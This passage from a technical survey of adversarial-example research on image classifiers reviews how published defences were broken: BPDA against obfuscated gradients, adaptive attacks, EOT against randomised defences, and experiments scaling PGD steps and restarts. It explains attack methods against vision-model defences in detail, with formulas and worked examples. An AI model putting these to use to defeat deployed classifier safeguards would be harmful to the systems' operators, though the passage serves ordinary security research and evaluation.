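Athalye and colleagues used the cleanest selection rule in the series. They studied every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who can't see the network. They attacked each defence at the perturbation bound its inventors had used, with between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

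| Defence | Dataset | Bound | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
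| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The $\ell_2$ bounds are scaled by the number of pixels. The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues report breaking the first six completely and Defense-GAN partially. The table leaves out the versions of thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend that were combined with adversarial training.

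Two entries need a caveat. Local intrinsic dimensionality was not intended as a defence, according to its inventors, although they had argued that it was hard to evade. The method missed high-confidence adversarial examples made against the classifier alone, so no adaptive attack was needed. Cascade adversarial training counts as unbroken with only 15% accuracy because its inventors had run a strong attack themselves and claimed just 16%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same bound, so surviving this study shows that a defence's accuracy was reported honestly but is weak evidence that the defence was effective.

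### Getting around a shattered gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding is an example. Its inventors wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour that some researchers blame for adversarial examples. A ten-level version replaces each colour value $x$ with ten digits, where digit $k$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $k/10$ and 0 otherwise, so 0.58 becomes 1111100000.

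An attacker who can change a value by at most 0.031 can raise 0.58 to 0.611, which changes the code to 1111110000. But PGD can't find this change, because the code, like a rounded input, is constant between jumps and so has a gradient of zero there.

The solution is backward pass differentiable approximation, usually shortened to BPDA. It extends the trick of ignoring a rounding step only in the gradient: the attacker computes the loss with the real defence, but swaps the awkward step for a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding the substitute is

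$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/10,\; 0),\; 1).$$

At 0.58, its ten entries are 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and five zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives the real code. (The paper has "floor", or rounding down, which would turn all ten into zeros and is presumably a slip.) One step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Encode 0.58 as 1111100000, feed the code to the network and compute the loss. This part is exact.
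2. Work backwards through the network, which is differentiable, to find how the loss changes with each of the ten digits. Call these numbers $g_1$ to $g_{10}$.
3. To get from the digits back to the colour value, use the slopes of the substitute. They are 1 for the first five entries and 0 for the others, so the estimated gradient is $g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5$.
4. Move the colour value by the step size in the direction of that estimate's sign, and project it back into the allowed range if necessary.

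If the estimate is positive each time and the step size is 0.01, the value goes from 0.58 to 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61. The sixth digit switches on at the third step, and the next exact forward pass measures the effect on the loss.

The estimate is crude, and in this example it ignores the sixth digit, the only one the attacker can change. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly wrong gradients are still useful over many steps, as long as the forward pass is exact. When they used the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

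Many other defences clean up an image before classifying it, by compressing it or smoothing out noise, and return something close to the original. The attacker can therefore substitute the identity function, which returns its input, for the cleaning step when computing the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding also introduced an attack designed for its digit codes. Under this attack, the network kept 50% accuracy at a bound of 0.031, and 80% when the attack was also used for adversarial training. BPDA reduced these accuracies to 0% and 30%. The combined defence was therefore worse than adversarial training without the encoding, which keeps 47%, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

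A BPDA step takes about as much compute as an ordinary PGD step, although the attack often needs more steps. The extra compute helped, but would have been useless without the differentiable substitute.

Athalye and Carlini (2018) soon applied the same methods to both of the white-box defences at that year's CVPR, a computer vision conference. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, they reduced the accuracy of both to 0% on ImageNet, using a bound of 4/255, which was stricter than the original papers had considered. The first defence swaps random pixels for their neighbours and then removes the noise, and they attacked it with BPDA. The second cleans each image with a neural network, and they broke it by running unmodified PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together. Its inventors had tested it only against attackers who did not know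 about the cleaning network. The attack therefore did not strictly contradict their results, but any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

These studies naturally led to the criticism that inventors hadn't tried hard enough to break their own defences, and by 2020 most were trying. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all. At least three of the thirteen papers still had no proper adaptive attack. They contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and those of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

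*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested whether the original evaluations of published defences had been good enough. It did not aim for 0% accuracy, and some of its attacks fell well short of defeating the defence. The table shows seven of the defences, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation bound is about 8/255 except for Ensemble Diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the new attack changed |
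|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 nearby points at each step |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed numerically unstable operations, then added targets and restarts |
| A new training loss (max-Mahalanobis centre) | 24% | under 0.5% | Aimed directly at the network's internal target for each wrong class |
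| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | Used larger steps, more steps, restarts and a second algorithm |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients over the defence's random choices |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Averaged gradients over the defence's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Attacked each wrong class separately with a better loss |

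In 2018 attackers had to invent tools such as BPDA. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques. The difficulty was choosing the right one for each defence, since no single technique would have worked on all thirteen.

Ensemble Diversity is the example that best supports the claim that more compute defeats defences. This defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that an image that fools one will not fool the others. The design does not interfere with gradients. But the original evaluation used only ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the bound, so an attack could barely reach the edge of the allowed box from its centre. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, partly because the defence seemed to outperform a strong adversarially trained network, which was unlikely.

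The attackers started with the inventors' own code. Tripling the step size, which requires no extra compute, cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, but more steps made no further difference. Running the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. The attackers then switched to an algorithm that starts from a badly distorted image the network already misclassifies and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions reduced it to 0%.

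Of the 48 points, 22 came from a better setting, 19 from extra steps and restarts, and the last 7 from a different algorithm. Compute mattered a great deal here, but the budgets were small. Even the three runs of 250 steps took only 750 gradient computations per image, which was a 75-fold increase because the original attack had used only 10.

The other case, a detector called The Odds are Odd, needed an insight that no number of steps could replace. It assumes that adversarial examples are less stable than natural images when someone adds random noise. For each image, it looks at how far the predicted class leads each rival class in the network's raw scores, and measures how much that lead shrinks under noise. If it shrinks too much, the detector rejects the image. In symbols, with $z$ for the scores, $y$ for the predicted class and $i$ for a rival, the quantity it checks is

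$$\big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big].$$

Suppose a classifier scores "frog" 8 points above any other class on a natural picture of a frog, and 7 points above with noise added, a drop of 1. PGD raises the score of a wrong class as high as it can, so that class might lead by 40 points without noise and 15 with it. The drop of 25 makes the adversarial example detectable. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change produces an example that barely crosses into the wrong class, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, so noise easily changes the prediction back to "frog".

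The original paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at a bound of 8/255. Its evaluation also included PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which rarely succeeded. Averaging makes the adversarial example more stable under noise, but PGD still drives the classifier's confidence far above its level on any natural image, and more steps would raise it further.

Tramèr and colleagues realised that the attacker needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. So they took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the altered image's scores match it:

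$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The attack with the new objective always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting adversarial examples. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. Averaging the objective over the noise as well reduced detection to 0%, below the detector's false alarm rate on natural images. The attack still used PGD as its search algorithm and changed only the objective.

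Breaking a third defence in the study, k-Winners-Take-All, took both a new idea and a lot of compute. The defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which deliberately makes the loss so jagged that its gradient is useless. Increasing PGD from 40 steps to 400 did not help, and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image smoothed out the jaggedness, and 100 steps of this were enough to break the defence. That is two million gradient computations for one image, far more than most published attacks use. A plain attack with the same compute would still have followed gradients that are accurate only within a tiny region.

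### Breaks since 2020

Some later defences, called adaptive test-time defences, run an optimisation for each input before answering, for instance to clean the image or adjust the network. ("Adaptive" describes the defence here, not the attack.) Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a representative selection and found that none was significantly better than an ordinary defence that does no extra work at test time. Some made the underlying network both slower and easier to attack. This failure differs from accuracy falling to zero under attack, since the underlying network may be quite robust by itself. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising.

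IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre defence in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the code that Sabre's inventors had used to evaluate it. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The inventors then added a component that was not in their paper, and after Carlini changed one more line, accuracy fell below that of the baseline. They revised the defence again, and he reduced accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. They released a fourth version, which he broke by changing the sign of one of the attack's settings.

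Breaking Sabre took little compute and hardly any attack design, because the original results were due to a programming error. Sabre is therefore weak evidence that clever attackers beat good defences, but it does show that peer reviewers at a top conference can miss a faulty evaluation that a one-line code change overturns.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", another defence from the same period, looked more credible. The changes needed to fool it were visible and meaningful to people, as researchers had previously noticed in networks that really are robust, and it had done well against AutoAttack, a widely used suite of standard attacks. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that it was less robust than claimed and that its gradients had made the earlier evaluation unreliable. The changes needed to fool ME-Net, an earlier defence,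 were also easy to interpret, and its robustness on CIFAR-10 also turned out to be low. Interpretable changes are therefore poor evidence that an attack has worked properly.

A break from March 2026 separates the effect of compute from the effect of design more clearly than any of these. The defence gives the network a second, "dummy" output for every real class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. During training, the network learns to label clean frogs as "frog" and adversarial frogs as "dummy frog". At test time, a program counts both labels as "frog". The network therefore doesn't have to treat clean and adversarial images identically, which usually lowers accuracy on clean ones.

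The trouble is what this does to a standard attack. Suppose "frog" scores 5, "dummy frog" 3 and "cat" 2. AutoAttack tries to push the "frog" score below the highest of the others, and the easiest way is to raise "dummy frog", as the network has learned to do. The attack reaches its goal, but the classifier still answers "frog". A real success requires some other class to beat both:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i,$$

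where $K$ is the number of real classes and $y+K$ is the dummy for class $y$.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss that pushes both scores down at once. Apart from a rescaling of the scores, it is

$$\alpha\, L(z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ puts more pressure on whichever of the two currently scores higher. With $c = 2$, close to the best value found, the example above gives $\alpha = 0.98$, so nearly all the pressure is on "frog". If the two scores become equal, $\alpha$ falls to 0.5, and if "dummy frog" then scores higher, the attack concentrates on it.

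On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, one such defence kept 58.6% accuracy after AutoAttack's 4,900 steps. The new attack took it to 32.0% in 100 steps, and it had already overtaken AutoAttack after three. A version with 1,000 steps, which also aimed at particular wrong classes, reached 29.5%. So the change of loss removed about 27 points while using a fraction of the compute, and ten times more steps together with the extra targets removed another 2.5. (The figures are not entirely consistent. A chart in the same paper gives 56.8%, 35.6% and 26.4% for what appears to be the same comparison.)

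This was only a partial break. The same 1,000-step attack left two other versions of the defence with 39.8% and 31.3% accuracy. Yu and colleagues had halved a claimed accuracy, but what remained was far from zero. These networks had also undergone a form of adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues had predicted something of this kind. They argued that for any particular attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. If that is right, no fixed attack can test every defence, whatever its budget. (A later section covers whether AI agents can take over the work of designing new attacks.)

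### What the record leaves open

The four surveys from 2017 to 2020 cover 34 defences, and attackers bypassed 32 of them at least partly. This ratio is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

These studies selected defences in different ways, so some are much better evidence than others of how often defences fail. The ICLR 2018 study is nearly a census of one conference, so its result does not depend on anyone's hunch about which papers looked weak. Carlini and Wagner took all the detectors from the earliest papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences for variety, and say that they reported every defence they had initially selected. They also passed over defences that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list, which if anything makes their sample less repetitive than the literature. The single-defence papers on Sabre, "Ensemble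 everything everywhere" and dummy classes are much weaker evidence about frequency, because researchers tend to attack defences that look suspicious and a failed attack gives them little to publish.

The four surveys also give no count of the defences nobody has attacked. Tramèr and colleagues write that they could not hope to evaluate everything published in the preceding few years. An unattacked defence might be robust, or it might not have interested anyone. The researchers who attack defences are also a small group, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four surveys. His results are easy to check, but the group's interests have affected which defences were attacked.

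It is also often unclear what a break refutes. The Sabre attacks refuted particular implementations. Another of the thirteen defences, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, counts how many PGD steps it takes to change an image's label, but its version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence to 0% accuracy, but thought it would probably have worked better with standard PGD. They also left open whether The Odds are Odd would hold up if someone built it on an adversarially trained network, where matching the scores of another image is much harder. They say that some of the techniques they attacked may have merit in another form.

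The idea behind k-Winners-Take-All failed, because it was meant to make gradients useless and attackers can get usable ones by averaging. Defense-GAN is the reverse of Sabre, because its principle is broken but its imperfect implementation is harder to beat. It replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, on the theory that the model can't produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues showed that it can, so a perfect implementation would have 0% accuracy under attack. The real implementation replaces images imprecisely, and these errors spoil many attacks. The researchers' best practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time, which is why the table shows 55%.

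The defences that kept some accuracy under attack mostly used adversarial training. Adversarial training itself kept 47% in 2018. Mixup inference fell to 43.9%, but its underlying network had gone through a kind of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the defence, so nearly all of the remaining accuracy came from that training. The asymmetrical detectors and the stronger version of ME-Net also used adversarial training. ME-Net without it is a small exception, keeping about 15%. Most of the other methods added little or nothing under a proper attack, and several made an adversarially trained network worse.

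The break studies therefore support the claim best for defences that work by obstructing the search for adversarial examples. For networks trained against strong attacks, the studies mostly show that the reported robustness was inflated. They contain only scattered evidence on whether more compute would defeat these networks completely, and that evidence does not suggest it would. After reducing the asymmetrical detectors' accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by one more point.

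## Experiments that give the same attack more steps and restarts

The most direct way to test whether compute alone defeats a defence is to run the same attack with more steps and restarts, then measure the model's remaining accuracy. Extra steps bring a PGD run closer to a nearby local maximum of the loss, while extra restarts let the attack search for other maxima.

### Peaks of similar height

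Mądry and colleagues examined how much restarts could matter. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell into a tight cluster with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs reached these similar losses at different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

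Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand every attack of that kind, and more compute would help the attacker little. They compared this to cryptography, where a system has to resist only attackers with a feasible amount of compute. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

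If PGD reached a higher peak from a share $p$ of starting points, all 100,000 runs would miss it with probability $(1-p)^{100000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.00003. So these ten images probably have no higher peak that PGD reaches from more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. Ten images are too few to show how often restarts matter across a test set.

Restarts lowered accuracy somewhat in the same paper's tests. At a bound of 0.3, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40 steps and 91.8% under one run of 100. Twenty restarts lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%. The largest attack used 50 times as many steps as the smallest and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points. This is compatible with clustered losses, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image that was already close to being misclassified.

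### Logit pairing under 50,000 times the compute

A family of defences from 2018 shows what happens when the peaks are not equally high. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar raw scores, or logits, to an image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$. They added a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss $J$:

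$$J + \lambda \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, $L$ measures how far apart two sets of logits are, $m$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They also tried two methods that need less computation because they don't require an attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. It is not obvious why making the scores for a random 3 and a random 7 more alike should protect either image, and Kannan and colleagues were surprised by how well clean pairing worked. Their main result was for adversarial logit pairing, which kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks used to measure the 27.9% ran for at most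 ten steps.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave PGD far more compute in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained their own networks for the two low-compute methods because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. They searched for the most damaging combination of step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 starting points and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images at a bound of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which equals the earlier bound of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale.

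| Training method | 40 steps of size 2.55 | 200 steps of size 50 | The same 200 steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, otherwise clean training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
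| *Gradient steps per image* | *40* | *200* | *2,000,000* |

From the first column to the last, the budget grows by a factor of 50,000. Logit squeezing loses nearly all its accuracy, while adversarial training loses about 7 percentage points.

The step size changed as well, so compute does not account for the whole drop. A pixel can have a range of up to 153, from 76.5 below its original value to 76.5 above. Forty steps of 2.55 cover at most 102, so a run that starts near one end of the range can't reach the other. With steps of 50, it can cross in four. The fall from 70.6% to 39.0% therefore comes from both five times the compute and a better step size, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

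Only the number of restarts changes between the second and third columns, so this comparison is cleaner. On the logit squeezing network, one run left 39.0% of images unbroken, and the 10,000 restarts broke 87% of those. On the adversarially trained network, the same extra compute broke only 5% of the images that had survived the first run, which is about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, bringing accuracy to zero would take roughly 75 more tenfold increases, or about $10^{81}$ gradient steps per image. Two measurements aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve, so this only illustrates how slow the decline is.

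Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly shifted points. It used 8,192 samples at each of 200 steps, about 1.6 million in all, and left the logit squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy. PGD lowered accuracy further with 200 gradients and a single start. In this experiment, taking more samples around one path was less effective than trying other starting points.

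### A case where adversarial training nearly fails too

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a perturbation bound of 16, twice the usual one. Accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 27.0% under a 10-step attack to 7.0% under 400 larger steps, and to 1.7% with 100 restarts. Under the same three attacks, accuracy with adversarial training fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then 6.7%. The adversarially trained network classified 65.7% of unaltered images correctly, so the strongest attack came close to defeating it.

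However, the amount of compute explains little of this result. An attack of ten steps had already reduced the network's accuracy to 16.0%, and the last hundredfold increase in budget lowered it by 0.9 points. The bound was large and the network was small, and Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks do worse under adversarial training. This case supports the view that some adversarially trained networks are weak, but not that they are strong until an attack uses more compute.

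More steps and restarts can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Kannan and colleagues released a network trained with adversarial logit pairing for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Under ten-step attacks aimed at random wrong labels, it kept 31.8% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network that Mosbach and colleagues built kept 25.5%. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 3.6% for the released network and 16.3% for the other.

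The ImageNet version did no better. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy of a released network to 0.6% within the original threat model. (The page for their code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, gives an accuracy of 0.1% and a 98.6% success rate at producing a randomly chosen wrong label.) They tested only this network, which was trained without the usual adversarial training, although Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining logit pairing with it. Mosbach and colleagues tested the combination on smaller datasets and found that logit pairing sometimes added a few points to adversarial training and sometimes nothing.

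### Why some curves collapse and others level off

A simple model explains both results. Suppose a single run of PGD from a random starting point breaks image $i$ with probability $p_i$. The image survives $r$ independent runs with probability $(1-p_i)^r$, so the expected accuracy on $n$ images is

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)^r.$$

As $r$ grows, the attack eventually succeeds on every image with $p_i$ above zero, and the curve levels off at the share of images with $p_i = 0$. An image with $p_i = 0.001$ survives a single run 99.9% of the time and 100 runs about 90% of the time, but almost never survives 10,000.

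Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images, using the MNIST network with clean logit pairing. For some images, only runs from a lucky starting point reached a loss above 2.3, the level beyond which an image is certainly misclassified. (At a loss of 2.3, the network gives the correct digit a probability of 10%, so at any higher loss one of the other nine digits must be more likely.) Mądry and colleagues had instead seen final losses in tight clusters, so their conjecture about PGD does not hold for every network. The penalty had filled the box with low peaks in the loss, where most runs got stuck, but had not removed the high ones.

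The model also shows that a flat stretch in a curve need not be the end of it. Imagine a network on which 40% of images fall to half of all runs, 30% fall to one run in a thousand, and 30% never fall:

| Restarts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 80% | 60% | 57% | 41% | 30% |

An evaluator who went from 10 restarts to 100 would see accuracy fall by only 3 points, even though the true limit is 27 points lower, and might reasonably conclude that the attack had converged. Evaluators often double the budget once or twice, which would not reveal this gap.

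### Adversarially trained networks at the usual bound

Two papers from 2019 show how the accuracy of stronger CIFAR-10 networks changes with the attack budget at the standard bound of 8/255. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet before adapting it to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100. Marius Mosbach then attacked the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

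Five times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and a thousand times as many runs lowered it by about another 4. An evaluator who varied only the number of steps would have missed most of the decline. Some of the 4 points may be noise, though, because Mosbach used a sample of 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training and tuned PGD against the resulting network. They tried 20, 40 and 60 steps at three step sizes, with five restarts each, and accuracy stayed between 62.5% and 63.4% in all nine combinations. They then fixed the attack at 40 steps and varied the restarts. Accuracy was 62.7% with two restarts, 62.4% with ten and 62.3% with twenty, a drop of 0.4 points for ten times the compute.

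Carmon and colleagues noted that far more steps or restarts might lower the figure further, as had happened with the network from Hendrycks and colleagues, but they kept to the budgets that papers usually report. Computing time is one reason to do so. Their standard attack, with 40 steps and five restarts, took half an hour on four graphics processors. At that rate, 1,000 restarts would take about four days and 10,000 about six weeks.

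These results are evidence against the claim that more steps and restarts alone can defeat every defence. If they could, 100,000 gradient steps per image should have reduced the accuracy of the network from Hendrycks and colleagues to far below 52.9%. But accuracy did keep falling slightly, so a published figure from 20 or 100 steps is probably a few points too high, even for a good defence.

### Pretrained networks from recent years

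Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured the effect of attack budget on 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Most of the encoders had no defence, and they included several families of vision transformers, which larger systems such as vision-language models now use as components. Huang and colleagues added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked it with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200, using five restarts at each of two step sizes. The shorter attack therefore took 100 gradient steps per image and the longer one 2,000.

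They used a tiny $\ell_2$ bound of 0.25, which is enough to change one colour value by a quarter of its range if nothing else changes. At larger bounds, the accuracy of many of these networks would already have been zero and could not have fallen further. They counted an image as surviving if the correct class still scored above the class that originally ranked second. This slightly overstates accuracy, because a third class might have scored above both.

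Survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, but by only 2.0 points for another, DINO ViT-S/16. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. Survival under the shorter attack did not predict the size of the later loss. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Another measurement from the same low-compute test, which Huang and colleagues called drift, was much more informative. Drift is how much further the ten-step attack reduced the correct class's lead than a single step did, divided by $L$, the most that the lead could shrink if the network were exactly linear near the image. Each encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

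For example, suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and $L$ is 2. One step reduces the lead by 1 and ten steps reduce it by 2.5, so the image is still classified correctly with a lead of 0.5, and the drift is (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75. If 200 steps can reduce the lead by 3.2, the image is misclassified. A high drift means that the network curves in a way that makes repeated steps more effective than one, so ten steps are unlikely to have found the point where the lead is smallest. If ten steps had reduced the lead barely more than one step did, we would have less reason to expect another 190 to reduce it much further.

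Even 200 steps were not always enough. On five of the encoders, Huang and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps on images that had survived 200. The longer attack broke 27.9% of those on which a single step had much less effect than the linear prediction but further steps had much more.

Four adversarially robust encoders in the study lost no accuracy when the attack's budget rose, in line with the earlier results on adversarial training. But the test was lenient on them, because the correct class typically led by several times $L$ and the attack was far from succeeding on most images at this bound. The test shows that undefended networks can have steep budget curves without any trick that obstructs gradients. It is weaker evidence of how robust networks behave at bounds that challenge them.

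### What a plateau can mean

When an accuracy curve levels off well above zero, the remaining images may have no adversarial examples within the bound, or the attack may almost never reach the ones that exist. In the model above, $p_i$ is zero or close to it in both cases, so the curve can't distinguish them. Accuracy on k-Winners-Take-All and the dummy-class defence held up under hundreds or thousands of steps but fell sharply once attackers changed the gradient estimate or the loss, so the original attacks had missed adversarial examples.

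Two clues help indicate which explanation applies. If the final losses from many starting points form one tight cluster, restarts are unlikely to help much, although a different loss function still might. Agreement between unrelated attacks is also reassuring. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, SPSA left 92.9% accuracy and a single run of PGD left 92.7%, whereas on the logit squeezing network the two attacks differed by 15 points. But agreement is not proof, since 10,000 restarts later reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 88.0%.

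A network trained on MNIST with adversarial logit pairing, but without ordinary adversarial training, kept 88.9% accuracy after two million attack steps per image, slightly more than an adversarially trained network. But when Mosbach and colleagues plotted its loss around several test images, they found a peak at the unaltered image, which can trap an attack that starts nearby. They left open whether such networks were more robust or only had a more distorted loss surface.

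Indirect evidence suggests that the plateaus of adversarially trained networks at least partly reflect real robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a robust CIFAR-10 network to build a new set of training images. For each original training image, they altered an unrelated image until the robust network's internal representations of the two matched. This kept the patterns the robust network relies on and removed most others. A new network trained normally on these images was substantially robust, even when it had a different architecture. Training images built the same way from a non-robust network gave almost no robustness.

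Ordinary training never runs PGD, so the new network can't have learned to obstruct PGD in particular. It more likely relied on patterns that small changes can't easily reverse. This result makes a real plateau more plausible, but Ilyas and colleagues also had to measure robustness with attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy is real. For networks small enough to search exactly, a complete verifier can compute the true accuracy at the same bound.

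## Defences that make each attack step expensive: randomness and purification

The experiments so far measured attacks in gradient steps, as if every step took about the same compute. Some defences increase the compute needed for each useful step. They either make random choices for each input, so that one gradient reflects only one set of choices, or process the image through hundreds of stages before classifying it, so that the gradient has to pass back through all of them. Such a defence can score well because few adversarial examples exist or because nobody has yet used enough compute to search for them properly.

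### Averaging over random choices

Random resizing and padding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, and a change that fools the network under one pattern often fails under another. The defence's inventors attacked a small fixed set of patterns at once, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible".

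Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using expectation over transformation, or EOT, which raises the average loss over all of the defence's random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker needs the gradient of that average. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample of draws is enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L(f(t(x)), y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y).$$

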